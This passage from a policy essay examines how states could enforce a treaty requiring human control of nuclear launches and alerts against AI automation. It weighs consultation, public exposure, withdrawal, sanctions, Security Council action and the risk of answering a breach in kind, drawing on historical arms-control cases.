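**Consultation** would normally come first, because an apparent breach may be a misunderstanding. It can work, though slowly. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Consultation may be harder for AI rules, because satellites can photograph a large building like a radar but not software.

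After an AI accident, even an honest government may be unable to explain what happened. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole, who warns that if the accident looked like aggression, calming the crisis would be exceedingly difficult. They add that the state might not be able to explain the failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't recur. Both would be easier with simple rule-based software.

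**Public exposure** also harms a violator's reputation, though probably only slightly in the first years, before the rule has become an established norm. The accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and the accused can deny the charge. In 2014, Washington publicly accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia was still denying it when the treaty ended five years later.

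**Withdrawal** frees the injured state from the rule, but it also ends any inspections and data exchanges. Cleobury raises the possibility that a state could secretly prepare for an activity during a moratorium and then revoke its promise. A notice period gives less warning with software than with missiles, because a state could keep a finished dispersal program on a disconnected computer and connect it on the day the notice expired.

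**Sanctions** could increase what a state loses by breaking the rule, without any change in nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that states announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, if their intelligence indicates that another state is building an automated launch system. The announcement makes the threat more believable. The threat would have less effect on Russia and North Korea, which already face extensive sanctions, and governments might be reluctant to sanction a major trading partner such as China over evidence they can't publish.

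**Security Council action**, such as mandatory sanctions, needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states, and the UN Charter lets them vote on sanctions against themselves. The Council therefore could not punish the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain without the offender's consent. The other four nuclear-armed states have no veto, but a permanent member could use its own to protect them. The Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on North Korea from 2006, but in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a new round.

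### The danger of answering in kind

Because these remedies are so limited, states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a two-party treaty may suspend it if the other party seriously breaches it. If one state builds extra missiles, the other can build some too, which is costly but restores a rough balance.

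Suspending a rule on human control would work differently, because a state that punished a breach this way would recreate the danger the rule was meant to prevent, and would share that danger. In the invented crisis, B's own reviews keep its missiles off launch-on-warning readiness until the test rocket has landed, even if A has automated its forces. If B had answered A's breach by automating its own forces, all four moves would be over by minute 8.

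Negotiators could deal with this by making some duties impossible to suspend. The Vienna Convention does so for certain humanitarian protections, which remain in force even after another party breaches the treaty. A nuclear AI treaty could do the same for human authorisation of launches and alerts, and let the injured state suspend technical cooperation or trade benefits instead. New START offers a partial precedent. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States withheld data and notifications, but both governments said they would continue to observe the treaty's limits. They also kept announcing missile launches under their 1988 agreement.

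A state that cheated would know its rival was still reviewing every move, and the compliant government might find this one-sided restraint hard to defend in public.

States could also make cheating less attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening forces that can survive a first strike, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to automate. Lin makes a similar point about giving up vulnerable silo missiles, which would remove the need to launch them on warning. The same reasoning applies to dispersal, since a submarine already at sea doesn't need to leave its base in two minutes. But a submarine takes years to build, and a rival may see it as part of an arms race, while a dispersal program would be much quicker to build and easier to hide.
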